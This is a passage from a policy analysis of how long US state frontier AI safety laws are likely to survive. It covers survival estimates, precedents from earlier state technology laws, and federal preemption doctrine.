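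SB 53 has gone at least 14 months without amendment, but nobody knows yet how long it will last unchanged. Statisticians call such a record "censored" because the data end before the law changes. Leaving censored laws out would exaggerate the risk of change, because only the laws that legislators had changed would remain, while treating them as permanent would understate it. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each law only for as long as there is a record of it. Each time a legislature changes a law, the calculation multiplies the running estimate of the share still unchanged by the fraction of laws under observation at that point that stayed unchanged.

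The table applies this method to the seven prominent AI laws from the previous section. The event is the first change of any kind after the governor signed the law, and the record ends in early December 2026.

| Months after signing | Event | Unchanged laws under observation | Estimated share unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | New York rewrites the RAISE Act | 7 | 6/7 = 86% |
| 5 | Record for Illinois SB 315 ends | 6 | 86% |
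| 12 | Utah amends its AI Policy Act | 5 | 86% × 4/5 = 69% |
| 13 | California amends SB 942 | 4 | 69% × 3/4 = 51% |
| 14 | Record for California SB 53 ends | 3 | 51% |
| 15 | Colorado delays SB 24-205 | 2 | 51% × 1/2 = 26% |
| 17 | Record for Texas HB 149 ends | 1 | 26% |

Three of the seven laws, or 43%, remain unchanged, which is higher than the survival estimate of 26% (30% if New York's baseline is the March 2026 text). The simple count weights Illinois' law, observed for five months, the same as Texas', observed for 17. But the last drop in the survival estimate is based on only two laws. If Colorado had delayed its act a few months later than it did, the estimate at 15 months would have been 51%.

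**Competing risks.** A state law can end in several ways, and one may prevent another. For example, a legislature has little reason to repeal a law that Congress has already preempted. Suppose a law faces a 5% chance of repeal each year and a separate 5% chance of preemption. Its chance of surviving both is about 90% over one year (0.95 × 0.95) and 60% over five. Legislatures would repeal about 20% of such laws within five years, compared with 23% if there were no risk of preemption, because Congress would preempt some laws before legislatures repealed them.

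An estimate based only on state repeals would therefore leave out half the risk in this example. Studies of Congress are a poor guide to the risk of federal preemption, because no higher legislature can override a federal statute, although courts can strike one down.

### What three young laws can show

No state has repealed an AI safety law outright, if New York's rewrite counts as an amendment. That record is compatible with a very wide range of repeal risks. If each of the three laws independently had the same chance, *p*, of being repealed over the period observed, the chance that all three would survive is (1 − *p*)^3.

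| True chance of repeal for each law | Chance that all three survive |
|---|---|
| 5% | 86% |
| 20% | 51% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 63% | 5% |

The conventional 95% upper bound on the repeal rate over the period is 63%, meaning that if the true rate were 63%, a record this good would occur only 5% of the time. The data alone therefore cannot rule out a rate as high as 63%, but other evidence, including the rarity of major repeals in Congress, suggests a much lower one.

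The three laws also have a short record, about two and a half years combined: 14 months for California's, almost 12 for New York's and five for Illinois'. If the chance of repeal is the same every year, it could be as high as about 70% given this record. To bring that upper bound below 5%, the laws would need 59 combined years without a repeal, or almost 20 years each.

Even these figures are too generous, because the three laws are not independent and so provide less information than three unrelated laws would. They share much of their text and bind the same companies, and one federal statute could displace all three at once.

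The evidence on amendments is only slightly better. Four of the seven laws in the earlier table have been changed, but the table lists the most prominent laws rather than a random sample. Even in a random sample, four out of seven would be consistent with a true share of changed laws anywhere from 18% to 90%.

### How far the federal findings apply to state AI laws

Few studies examine how long state laws last. Researchers have often studied how a policy spreads from state to state, but Karch and Cravens (2021), in *Rapid Diffusion and Policy Reform*, point out that researchers have paid limited attention to what happens after a state adopts it. Clinton and Richardson (2019), in *Lawmaking in American Legislatures*, write that it is unclear whether explanations of lawmaking in Congress also apply to state legislatures.

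Karch and Cravens studied "three strikes" laws, which impose long sentences on repeat offenders and spread rapidly in the 1990s. California's law withstood several attempts at reform over 18 years, according to LSE (2015). Then, in 2012, voters passed a ballot measure that limited its life sentences to people whose third conviction was for a serious or violent crime. The change came well after the ten-year point at which the risk of federal repeal drops. Federal statutes cannot be changed by ballot measure, but opponents or supporters of SB 53 could use one to change that law.

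The explanation from federal studies has so far fit state AI laws poorly. Ragusa and Birkhead describe repeal as a new majority party undoing its rival's work, but in all four states that have changed a prominent AI law, the party that passed the law still controlled the legislature when it was changed. Maltzman and Shipan's results would not have predicted trouble in Colorado either, because Democrats held the governorship and both chambers when the act passed in May 2024.

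Colorado's experience also casts doubt on one of Ragusa's broader claims, that there is little evidence that repeals are sincere attempts to fix defective laws. The governor who signed the act and the senator who sponsored it both agreed to revise it. Industry lobbying played a large part in the revision, with little role for conflict between the parties. The same is true of New York, where Democrats disagreed with each other. For state AI laws, doubts within the governing party have so far been a better warning sign of amendment or repeal than a change of majority.

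Some federal findings probably apply to the states. A repeal in California, New York or Illinois must normally pass two chambers and get past the governor, much as a federal repeal must pass Congress and get past the president. These requirements make existing laws hard to remove in both systems, so outright repeal is probably rare in the states too. An amendment must meet the same requirements, but legislators can bargain over its terms.

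The focus on major legislation also makes these findings harder to apply to the frontier AI laws. Ragusa and Birkhead looked for major repeals, and Maltzman and Shipan studied major laws. Major laws attract more opponents than obscure statutes do, but also more defenders. The frontier AI laws are well known among AI companies and policy experts, but they directly affect only a handful of firms. It is hard to say whether their durability will be closer to that of landmark laws or that of technical regulation that few voters notice.

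Legislatures may also revisit AI laws sooner because the technology changes quickly. The federal pattern of rising risk over ten years comes from laws on subjects such as tax, banking and welfare. The frontier AI laws depend on training compute and dangerous capabilities, which can both change greatly in two or three years. Those changes can give legislators reason to strengthen the laws, as the calls to expand SB 53 show.

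Early patterns in state policy can mislead. Mallinson and Jansa examined 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted, and found that key results changed depending on when they ended the observation period. They studied how policies spread, not how long they survive, but the same problem applies here. The vulnerability of state AI laws before they take effect may last, or it may only reflect that most of them have not been in force long enough for anything else to happen.

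## What became of earlier state laws on technology?

Of seven earlier groups of state technology laws, Congress overrode most of two, preserved much of a third and left the other four alone. States changed all four of those, but usually kept the main duty. All seven groups began when federal law was missing or weak, and all are more than five years old, so there has been time for them to be amended, repealed or preempted. They are well-known examples rather than a random sample, so they are better evidence of how overrides happen than of how often they happen.

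### Overridden by Congress: spam and food labels

By 2003, more than 35 states had laws on spam, or unsolicited commercial email. Legitimate marketers could satisfy nearly all of them with one set of practices, such as honest subject lines, valid contact details and a way to opt out, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Spam Gets Canned* (2003). Those practices stopped being enough in September 2003, when California banned commercial email to anyone who had not agreed in advance to receive it. Delaware had a similar "opt-in" law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Passes Antispam Legislation* (2003), but few national marketers could afford to avoid California.

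California's opt-in law, which required marketers to get people's consent before emailing them, was due to take effect on January 1, 2004. Congress had considered dozens of spam proposals without passing one. The California law led email marketers to lobby for a milder national rule that would override state laws, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *CAN SPAM Act* (2004). President George W. Bush signed that rule, the CAN-SPAM Act, on December 16, 2003. It took effect on the day California's law would have, so the opt-in requirement never applied. The federal act lets marketers email people until they opt out.

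Under *15 USC 7707*, the act displaces state laws written specifically to regulate commercial email. Its savings clause, which lists the kinds of state law that survive, lets states prohibit "falsity or deception" in commercial email and apply general laws on matters such as contracts, trespass and fraud. The override still reached well beyond the law that prompted it. For example, a few states required marketers to label their messages as advertisements. Marketers had been willing to do so, but a labelling rule doesn't obviously fit any of the exceptions.

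CAN-SPAM's exception for deception has kept some state laws in active use. Washington's 1998 Commercial Electronic Mail Act bans misleading subject lines, and in April 2025 the state's supreme court applied it to emails from the retailer Old Navy that misstated how long a sale would last. Recipients could claim $500 per email without proving harm, and they filed more than 100 lawsuits against retailers, according to Kelley Drye's *Washington Amends State Anti-Spam Law*. Retailers argued that CAN-SPAM preempted the state law, but as of April 2026 federal district courts in Washington had rejected that argument every time, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

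The retailers did better in the legislature. An amendment that took effect on June 11, 2026 lowered the damages and required plaintiffs to show that the sender knew the subject line was misleading, as McDermott's *Washington's CEMA amendment is live* (2026) explains. Washington's rule had survived for 22 years after the federal override when the state weakened it.

Vermont's law on genetically modified (GMO) food lasted a much shorter time. Act 120, which the governor signed in May 2014, required labels starting July 1, 2016 on food produced with genetic engineering. Opponents chose Vermont for their lawsuit because its law, unlike similar measures passed in Maine and Connecticut, had no "trigger clause" making it wait for other states to act, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *First Amendment challenge to Vermont GMO labeling law does not stand up* (2014).

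In April 2015 a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement of Vermont's GMO labeling law and dismissed many of the food companies' claims against it, but she let some free-speech claims continue, according to Covington's *Court Allows Vermont's GMO Labeling Law to Go into Effect* (2015). That year the House of Representatives passed a bill for voluntary labels, which raised the question of whether Congress would override Vermont's law.

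Vermont's Act 120 took effect on schedule and was enforceable for about a month. President Barack Obama signed a national labelling law on July 29, 2016. According to High (2016), a lawyer who followed the case, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) stated on August 1 that the new law preempted state labelling requirements, and Vermont's attorney general announced on August 2 that he would stop enforcing Act 120. The state had also given packaged foods with a long shelf life a grace period until January 2017, so the act was never fully enforced.

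The federal law kept Vermont's basic idea of mandatory labels. Vermont's attorney general, William Sorrell, claimed credit for this, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Vermont Attorney General Sorrell will not enforce GMO food labeling law*. He had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports his claim. *Vermont Will Not Enforce Food Labeling Law*, a statement by the dairy industry group IDFA, says the state law had already led some companies to change their labels and others to pause shipments to Vermont. Vermont's labeling requirement ended at once, but USDA had two years to write the federal rules.

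### Partly preserved: chemical rules

More than 30 states had restricted individual chemicals, including lead, mercury and some flame retardants, by the time Congress reformed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. They had done so in place of federal action, according to K&L Gates' *Lautenberg Act Summary*. The reform did not displace all of these rules at once. It works one chemical at a time, in three stages:

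1. States may regulate any chemical, or any use of it, that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has not yet addressed.
2. While EPA evaluates a chemical's risks, states must usually pause new restrictions on it. A state can ask for a waiver, which takes effect automatically if EPA does not decide within 180 days.
3. EPA's final decision generally displaces state restrictions on that chemical, whether EPA finds it safe or regulates it. A state rule identical to the federal one survives.

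Two cut-off dates protect older state rules. States can keep enforcing any restriction they adopted before April 22, 2016, two months before the president signed the reform. They can also keep acting under any law in force on August 31, 2003. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's summary, *Preemption under FRL21* (2016), the second date was an indirect way of saving two well-known statutes: California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about hazardous chemicals, and Massachusetts' Toxics Use Reduction Act.

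Suppose one state banned a flame retardant in March 2016 and another passed an identical ban that May. If EPA later issued a weaker restriction, the first state could keep its ban, but the second would usually lose it. K&L Gates' *The Most Contentious Issue* (2016) calls these protections for existing rules a critical part of the compromise. They let states with strict rules accept a federal law and keep them.

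Federal preemption under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) has also been slow by design. Bloomberg Law's *TSCA Preemption* (2017) projected that EPA would evaluate no more than about 20 chemicals at a time, out of thousands on the market.

The reform also preserves state laws that require companies to disclose information about chemicals. Because the frontier AI laws mostly require disclosure, a federal AI law with a similar exception might leave most of their duties in place. A federal law modelled on CAN-SPAM would probably preserve only their ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and states could no longer require companies to produce a framework or report incidents.

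### Left standing: breach notices, biometric data and consumer privacy

California passed the first breach notification law in 2002. It requires businesses and state agencies to tell people when someone obtains their unencrypted personal data. Other states copied it, and in 2018 Alabama became the fiftieth state to pass one. Congress has considered many bills for a national standard, but federal notification rules still cover only some sectors, such as health care. California has amended its law several times, mostly to cover more kinds of data, such as medical records and online passwords.

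Data breach notification laws are the closest parallel to the incident reporting requirements in the frontier AI laws. Both require a company to disclose a failure after it happens, and neither tells the company how to build its product. But data breaches happen constantly, and millions of voters receive letters about them. Few people will see an AI incident report, because companies send those reports to the state.

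Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to give notice and get consent before they collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. In a 2023 case against the restaurant chain White Castle, the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan could be a separate violation. A worker who scanned a finger four times a day, five days a week, for 50 weeks could then claim $1 million to $5 million.

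The legislature responded in August 2024 by limiting damages to one award per person for each method of collection (ArentFox Schiff, *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*). That worker's claim fell to between $1,000 and $5,000. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limit to cases already pending when the limit was enacted (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026). The duties to give notice and get consent have survived for 18 years, but companies now risk much smaller damages for breaking them than they did in 2023.

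Legislators passed the California Consumer Privacy Act in June 2018 so that the backers of a stricter ballot measure would withdraw it. The act gives people the right to see the data that businesses hold about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. Legislators amended the act within three months and again in 2019, before it took effect in January 2020.

In November 2020, California voters approved Proposition 24, which expanded the California Consumer Privacy Act and created an agency to enforce it. The measure lets legislators amend the act by majority vote, but only in ways that further its purpose of protecting privacy. Anyone who wants to weaken it substantially must now persuade the voters, the courts or Congress. SB 53 has no such protection, so a simple majority of California's legislators could weaken it if the governor agreed.

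### Reversed by the state: Virginia's facial recognition ban

In 2021 Virginia barred local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition software unless a statute expressly allowed it. Legislators approved the governor's final changes to the bill 99–1 in the House and unanimously in the Senate, according to Government Technology. The ban took effect that July, and the legislature voted to lift it eight months later.

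Virginia's replacement law, which took effect in July 2022, let police use facial recognition software for listed purposes, such as identifying a suspect, a victim or a missing person. It required the software to score at least 98% on a federal accuracy test, with little variation between demographic groups. Police could not use it to track people in public in real time or cite a match as probable cause for a warrant, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022).

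Several legislators said they had always seen Virginia's 2021 facial recognition ban as temporary (Insurance Journal, 2022). Concern about crime had also grown, and federal tests showed that the software had become more accurate. Developers had little say in the 2021 ban but came prepared to lobby in 2022 (Carrier Management, 2022). Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police, hired six lobbyists (Biometric Update, *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*).

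Few Virginia police departments used facial recognition once they were allowed to. In a state survey, 151 of 154 departments said they had not used it in 2023 or 2024, most often because they lacked the money or had never considered it (Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services, *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies*, 2025).

Virginia's 2022 law on police use of facial recognition expired on July 1, 2026, under a sunset clause, according to the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026). The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* shows that the ban on campus police using the technology has returned in its 2021 wording. The ban on local police using it should have returned too, because the 2022 law had loosened both bans. The bans never covered state police, who are no longer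 subject to the 2022 law's limits.

A study that ended in 2022 would have recorded Virginia's ban as lasting one year. The case also shows that a lopsided vote offers a law limited protection. Virginia's 99–1 vote was nearly as one-sided as the 110–0 vote for Illinois' AI safety law, but legislators still changed their minds within a year.

### What separates the cases

The table sets out the seven cases. The times run from the governor's signature, except where noted.

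| State law | What it required | What changed it | How long that took | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-spam laws | Honest email and opt-outs; prior consent in California | CAN-SPAM Act, 2003 | 3 months for California's opt-in rule | Rules against deception |
| Vermont's GMO labels | Labels on genetically engineered food | Federal labelling law, 2016 | 2 years and 3 months | The idea of mandatory labels, in federal law |
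| Chemical rules | Limits or warnings for individual chemicals | Federal reform, 2016 | Varies by state and chemical | Older restrictions and disclosure laws |
| Breach notification | Notice to people whose data someone obtains | State amendments | About 5 years to a major extension in California | Everything, with additions |
| Illinois' biometric law | Notice and consent | State amendment, 2024 | 16 years | The duties, with lower damages |
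| California's privacy act | Rights to see and delete data and stop its sale | State amendments, then a ballot measure | 3 months to the first amendment | Most rights, with additions |
| Virginia's facial recognition ban | No police use without a statute | State law of 2022, now expired | 1 year | The ban, after a four-year gap |

**The cost of following different state rules** best distinguishes the overridden laws from the others. An email address does not show which state its owner lives in, so a marketer had to apply California's rule to everyone or risk breaking it. A food company had to print separate packaging for Vermont, relabel its products nationwide or stop shipping to the state. By contrast, an employer can comply with Illinois' biometric law by changing how it uses fingerprint scanners in Illinois, without changing anything at its other sites, and a Virginia police department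 has only one state's rules to follow.

For now, a developer can write one framework that satisfies the frontier AI laws of all three states, because the statutes share most of their text. Marketers could similarly comply with the 35 or so state spam laws that existed before September 2003. A state ban on releasing certain models would be harder to accommodate, because a developer can't easily build a separate frontier model for each state. Such a ban could provoke a federal law that also overrides the milder state laws, as California's opt-in rule for spam did.

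Congress replaced the state rules with a federal one in all three cases where it acted. It has passed no comparable general rule for breach notices, biometric data or consumer privacy. The pattern predicts less than it seems to, because Congress wrote the federal rules on spam and food labels in the same bills that displaced the state laws. It does suggest that Congress finds it easier to replace state rules than to leave a gap. A federal rule can still be weaker than the state rules it replaces, as CAN-SPAM was, or come after the state duty has ended.

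**Industry strongly supported a single standard** in the cases where federal law overrode state laws. Marketers supported CAN-SPAM mainly because it displaced state laws, according to FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers' Clogged Inboxes*. Chemical companies also wanted a national system, but states and environmental groups had enough influence to win exceptions. The House passed its version of the chemicals bill 398–1 in June 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service, so preemption can attract both parties when it comes with stronger federal regulation and protects existing state rules.

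**Private lawsuits** have led states to cut penalties, but they have not led Congress to override the laws. In both Illinois and Washington, the state supreme court read an old statute broadly, plaintiffs could claim large sums without proving much harm, and the legislature reduced the damages within about a year and a half. The frontier AI laws are much less exposed to such cuts because only the attorney general can seek their main penalties. But an attorney general who loses interest can leave the laws unenforced, whereas private plaintiffs kept the Illinois and Washington laws active for years.

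Both overrides also came within a month of a strict state law's start date. Bush signed CAN-SPAM 16 days before California's opt-in rule was due to begin, and Obama signed the labelling law 28 days after Vermont's began. An approaching deadline gives companies a reason to accept a federal compromise they might otherwise resist. If the same pressure applies to AI, Congress may be more likely to act around January 2027 and January 2028, when the next state duties begin. But two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, and Congress let the start dates of California's privacy act and SB 53 pass without overriding either law.

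### How the choice of cases changes the rate of override

Congress displaced the main state duties in two of the seven cases, or 29%. The table shows how that share changes under other defensible ways of counting, such as including California's net neutrality law, which survived a court challenge.

| Cases counted | Overridden | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| All seven, counting chemical rules as overridden | 3 of 7 | 43% |
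| Without Vermont's food labels | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| Without Virginia's limits on police | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| With California's net neutrality law | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| Only food labels and breach notices, which both require disclosure | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Each state's law counted separately, without chemical rules | 37 of 90 | 41% |

Most of these choices are defensible. Vermont's law concerned food, which has little in common with software, but like the frontier laws, it made companies disclose something about a new technology. Virginia's ban regulated police departments rather than an industry, so no companies had to comply with rules that differed from state to state. Leaving the ban out makes the remaining cases more comparable to AI laws and raises the rate.

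The last row assumes 36 spam laws and 50 breach laws, and it treats every spam law as overridden, although some, like Washington's, largely survived. Counting each law separately also makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. A single act of Congress accounts for 36 of the 37 overrides, and the 50 breach laws all survived because Congress never passed a general replacement. The three frontier AI laws could likewise be overridden or survive together.

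Even if the seven were a random sample, two overrides would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 71%. The seven are also famous cases, which may bias the rate in either direction. Writers on preemption remember CAN-SPAM and Vermont because Congress stepped in, which would make overrides look too common. But industries that lobby early can persuade states to drop a bill before it passes, and a list of enacted laws omits those bills.

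A yearly rate allows for the laws' different ages. Excluding the chemical rules, which have no single start date, the other six groups existed for a combined total of about 64 years before Congress overrode them or the record ended in December 2026, counting the spam laws from Washington's in 1998 and the breach laws from California's in 2002. Congress overrode two of the six, a rate of about 3% a year. How long the laws lasted varied widely. California's opt-in rule lasted three months and Vermont's labelling law just over two years, while the breach laws have lasted 24 years and the biometric law 18. The three frontier AI laws are all younger than Vermont's law was when Congress displaced it.

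## How can an act of Congress override a state AI law?

Congress can override a state AI law by passing a statute that says so, or by passing one that the state law contradicts, obstructs or intrudes on. If it does neither, the state law stands. How much of the state law is overridden depends mostly on the wording of the federal one. For example, California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A few words in a federal clause could determine whether that duty survives in full, in part or not at all.

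### Why Congress has to act

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. According to Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017), the clause is a rule for choosing between laws, and only a valid federal law can prevail under it. Because the clause gives Congress no power of its own, Congress would have to base an AI statute on another power, most likely its power to regulate interstate commerce.

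A failed bill therefore doesn't override state law, and neither does a consensus in Washington that AI needs a single national rule. State law also usually survives on subjects that a federal statute leaves out. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a legal primer for Congress, cite O'Melveny & Myers v. FDIC (1994), in which the Supreme Court presumed that state law still governs whatever a detailed federal scheme does not address. If Congress passed a long act on chip exports and AI fraud, for example, SB 53's reporting duty would normally remain in force.

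President Trump's December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, as the Harvard Law Review noted. The order did not itself displace any state law. Courts can strike down a state law that burdens interstate commerce too heavily even when Congress has not acted, but they do so under a constitutional doctrine separate from preemption.

### Express preemption

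Some federal statutes contain a clause describing the state laws they displace. Courts then decide whether the state law fits that description. Drafters often copy these clauses from older statutes, and the Supreme Court has given several stock phrases a fairly settled meaning.

| Wording of the federal clause | How the Supreme Court has read it | Case |
|---|---|---|
| State laws "related to" a subject | Covers laws that refer to the subject or have a significant connection with it, but not remote effects | Morales v. Trans World Airlines (1992), on airline fares |
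| Federal rules "covering" a subject | Displaces state law only where federal rules largely absorb the subject | CSX v. Easterwood (1993), on railroad safety |
| Requirements "in addition to, or different than" federal ones | Displaces any state requirement that does not match, even if a company could obey both | National Meat Association v. Harris (2012), on slaughterhouses |
| State "requirements" | Normally includes duties that judges have developed, such as the duty to take reasonable care | Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), on medical devices |
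| "A law or regulation" of a state | Covers statutes and agency rules, but not claims under judge-made law | Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine (2002), on boats |

"Related to" is the most dangerous of these phrases for a disclosure law. The federal statute on employee benefits uses it, and the Supreme Court has held that the statute displaces state rules on disclosing information about health plan benefits. Extra words can narrow the phrase considerably. Congress displaced state laws related to trucking prices, routes and services, but only "with respect to the transportation of property," so the Court let a car owner sue a towing company over how it stored and disposed of his car.

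The presumption against preemption used to help states more than it does now. Under this rule, courts assume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless it made that purpose clear. The Supreme Court has applied the presumption inconsistently, and in a 2016 case about Puerto Rico's debts it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute has an express preemption clause. According to Adkins and colleagues, four federal appeals courts had adopted that view by May 2023, while a fifth still applied the presumption in areas that states have historically regulated.

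One of the four is the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. If Congress passed an express preemption clause on AI, federal judges there would probably read it without a presumption in favor of SB 53. None of the five courts covers New York or Illinois, so whether the presumption applies may be less settled for the other two frontier laws. The presumption matters more when a company argues that a federal statute displaces state law by implication.

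### Field preemption

Field preemption can apply without an express preemption clause. Courts infer that Congress left the states no room to regulate when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that state law is excluded. The leading modern case is Arizona v. United States (2012). Federal law already required noncitizens to carry a registration document, and Arizona made it a state crime to break that rule. The Court held that Arizona's law was preempted, even though it imposed no new duty, because Congress had occupied the whole field of registration and so excluded even state laws that supported the federal one.

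No federal statute comes close to occupying the field of AI safety. Congress could occupy it by setting up a federal licensing system for frontier models with its own reports, deadlines and penalties. SB 53's incident-reporting requirement would then be in much the same position as Arizona's registration offense. But the Court has refused to infer field preemption merely because a federal scheme is comprehensive.

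The Court also tends to define the fields that federal law occupies narrowly. Nuclear safety is one such field, but in English v. General Electric (1990) the Court let a worker at a nuclear laboratory bring a state claim that her employer had punished her for reporting safety problems. The Court reasoned that such claims might influence the laboratory's safety decisions, but not directly and substantially enough to fall within the federal field. By the same reasoning, SB 53's whistleblower protections could survive even if a federal licensing system displaced the law's other duties.

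### Conflict preemption

One form of conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both the federal law and the state law. The Court's standard example is a federal law that forbids selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law that forbids selling them with less than 8%.

It is often unclear whether federal law overrides a state law. In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), a patient argued under state law that a drug's label should have carried a stronger warning. The maker replied that federal law controlled the label. The Supreme Court allowed the claim because federal rules let the maker of a brand-name drug strengthen its warning without first getting federal approval. Two years later, in PLIVA v. Mensing, the Court rejected similar claims against makers of generic drugs, who must copy the brand-name label. They could have asked the federal regulator to change that label, but the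 Court held that federal law overrides a state requirement that a company cannot meet without the regulator's help.

Different federal and state deadlines would not normally create this kind of conflict. If a federal law gave developers 30 days to report an incident, a company that reported on day 10 would satisfy both that law and SB 53. But if a federal order required the company to keep the incident secret, the company could not obey both the order and SB 53. The provision of SB 53 that allows redactions to comply with federal law covers the documents developers publish, but not incident reports.

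The other form of conflict preemption applies when a state law is an obstacle to a federal purpose. In Geier v. American Honda (2000), federal rules let carmakers choose between airbags and other automatic restraints. A driver sued Honda under state law for not installing an airbag. The Court ruled for Honda because regulators had wanted a mix of devices, partly to lower costs and to give the public time to accept airbags. In Williamson v. Mazda (2011), federal rules let carmakers choose between two kinds of seatbelt. The Court let a state-law suit over Mazda's choice proceed because preserving that choice was not a significant federal aim.

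Congress's reason for choosing a federal deadline could therefore matter as much as the deadline's length. If Congress chose 30 days so that developers could fix a security hole before anyone outside the company learned of it, California's 15-day duty would look like an obstacle to that goal. If Congress chose 30 days because it was a convenient number, the California duty would probably survive.

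This is the least predictable kind of preemption. Supreme Court Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch have called for the Court to abandon it because it leads judges to strike down state laws based on purposes that Congress never wrote into the statute. As of 2023, theirs was a minority view.

### The drafting choices

Congress can avoid much of this uncertainty by stating in the act how far it overrides state law. It can also combine the options below, for example by setting a ceiling on safety framework requirements and a floor for incident reporting.

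| Choice | What it does | Likely effect on the frontier AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Sets a minimum that states may exceed | They stay, and developers follow the strictest rule |
| Ceiling | Forbids states to require more | Duties that go beyond the federal rule fall |
| Moratorium | Stops states from making or enforcing a class of laws for a set period | Duties in that class are suspended |
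| Savings clause | Keeps named kinds of state law alive | Depends on the list, which might include whistleblower protection |
| Cut-off date | Treats older and newer state laws differently | Existing duties may stay while later amendments fall |
| Expiry | Ends the federal override on a set date | State duties can apply again |

Many federal consumer laws set a floor by displacing only "inconsistent" state laws. Some add that a state law is not inconsistent merely because it protects consumers better. Without that provision, a company could argue that a stricter state deadline is inconsistent with a looser federal one.

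A savings clause does not always protect state law from preemption. The federal car safety statute in Geier had one, which provided that meeting federal standards did not exempt anyone from liability under judge-made law. The Court relied on it to hold that the statute's express preemption clause did not cover the driver's lawsuit, but still found the lawsuit impliedly preempted as an obstacle to federal policy. A state that wants a savings clause in a federal AI act should therefore ask for one that also rules out implied preemption.

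If Congress sets a cut-off date, the effect depends on whether the date applies to when a law passes or when its duties begin. Suppose Congress preempted all state AI laws passed after January 1, 2027. The three frontier laws would survive, including the Illinois audits that begin in 2028. But if California amended SB 53 in spring 2027 to cover incidents like the Hugging Face hack, the new duty would be preempted. If the clause instead applied to any duty that takes effect after the cut-off, Illinois would also lose its audit and framework requirements.

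### Murphy v. NCAA and the bare moratorium

Congress may regulate people and companies, but it may not give orders to state governments. The Supreme Court applied this principle, known as the anticommandeering doctrine, in Murphy v. NCAA (2018). A federal statute had barred states from authorizing sports betting but had not made the betting itself a federal crime. The Court struck down that provision because it dictated what laws state legislatures could pass.

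The Court also explained that ordinary preemption is different because it applies to private parties. Congress gives them a duty or a right, which overrides any contrary state law. Many preemption clauses are phrased as orders to states. One, for example, forbids states to "enact or enforce" laws on airline prices, but the Court read it as giving airlines a right to set their prices subject only to federal rules.

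A federal act that set its own deadline for incident reports and barred states from setting a different one would easily pass this test, since it would regulate developers directly. A bare moratorium, which blocks state laws without putting a federal rule in their place, is a harder case. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed one that would have stopped states from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years. It never became law, so no court has ruled on it.

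Opponents said the House text was the kind of order to the states that the Court had forbidden. Riggs replies in *Moratoria After Murphy* that the Court expressly refused to treat the phrasing as decisive. A clause addressed to states can still be valid if it can fairly be read as giving rights to private parties. He is almost certainly right about this, because otherwise the airline clause would also be unconstitutional.

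Opponents have better support for the argument that Congress must regulate something before it can preempt state law. The Court wrote in Murphy that every form of preemption rests on a federal law that regulates private conduct, and a bare moratorium contains no rules for developers to follow. Riggs answers that Congress can create a right without building a regulatory system around it, as it did in 1866 when it gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts. He also points out that courts already strike down some state laws that burden interstate commerce when no federal statute exists, and argues that Congress should be able to do the same by statute. Finally, he argues that if Congress repealed the federal duties in a valid preemption law, the rest of the law would not become an order to the states.

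A moratorium that applies only to new laws also makes it hard to name any conduct that federal law gives everyone a right to engage in. Riggs imagines that California bans students from using AI to write essays, Congress then blocks new state AI laws, and Montana passes the same ban. Only Montana's ban would be blocked, so students could use AI for their essays there but not in California. Riggs proposes describing the right instead as a right not to be subject to a certain kind of state law. He compares it to the constitutional protection of religion, which doesn't entitle believers to break speed limits on the way to church but does protect them from laws that single out religion.

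A bare moratorium would probably survive because it would free developers from state duties, whereas the betting law gave nobody a new freedom and forced states to keep restrictions on their own residents. The main risk comes from the Court's sentence about regulating private conduct. Riggs notes that the Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause because the accompanying federal rules were too limited, but that doesn't mean it would approve a clause with no rules at all. Congress could reduce the risk by adding even a modest duty for developers. Riggs, who thinks broad preemption without a federal standard would be bad policy, suggests wording the moratorium as immunity for private parties.

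The doctrine does prevent Congress from ordering California to repeal SB 53. Congress also cannot make the state's Office of Emergency Services collect incident reports for a federal agency, because the Court held in Printz v. United States (1997) that Congress may not force state officials to run a federal program.

### One duty and one lawsuit under three federal clauses

Congress could, for example, require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a federal agency within 30 days. It could then set a floor, which would let states require faster or fuller reports, or a ceiling, which would bar states from imposing any safety requirement on frontier models that adds to or differs from the federal ones. Congress could also impose no federal duty and only ban state laws that target the development of AI models.

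These clauses might displace state negligence law as well as duties like SB 53's 15-day duty. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for failing to take reasonable care. The rules for such a lawsuit come mostly from judges and apply to everyone. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) does not change them, because it states that the act does not limit any rights or remedies under existing law.

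| Federal clause | SB 53's 15-day report | Hospital's negligence lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
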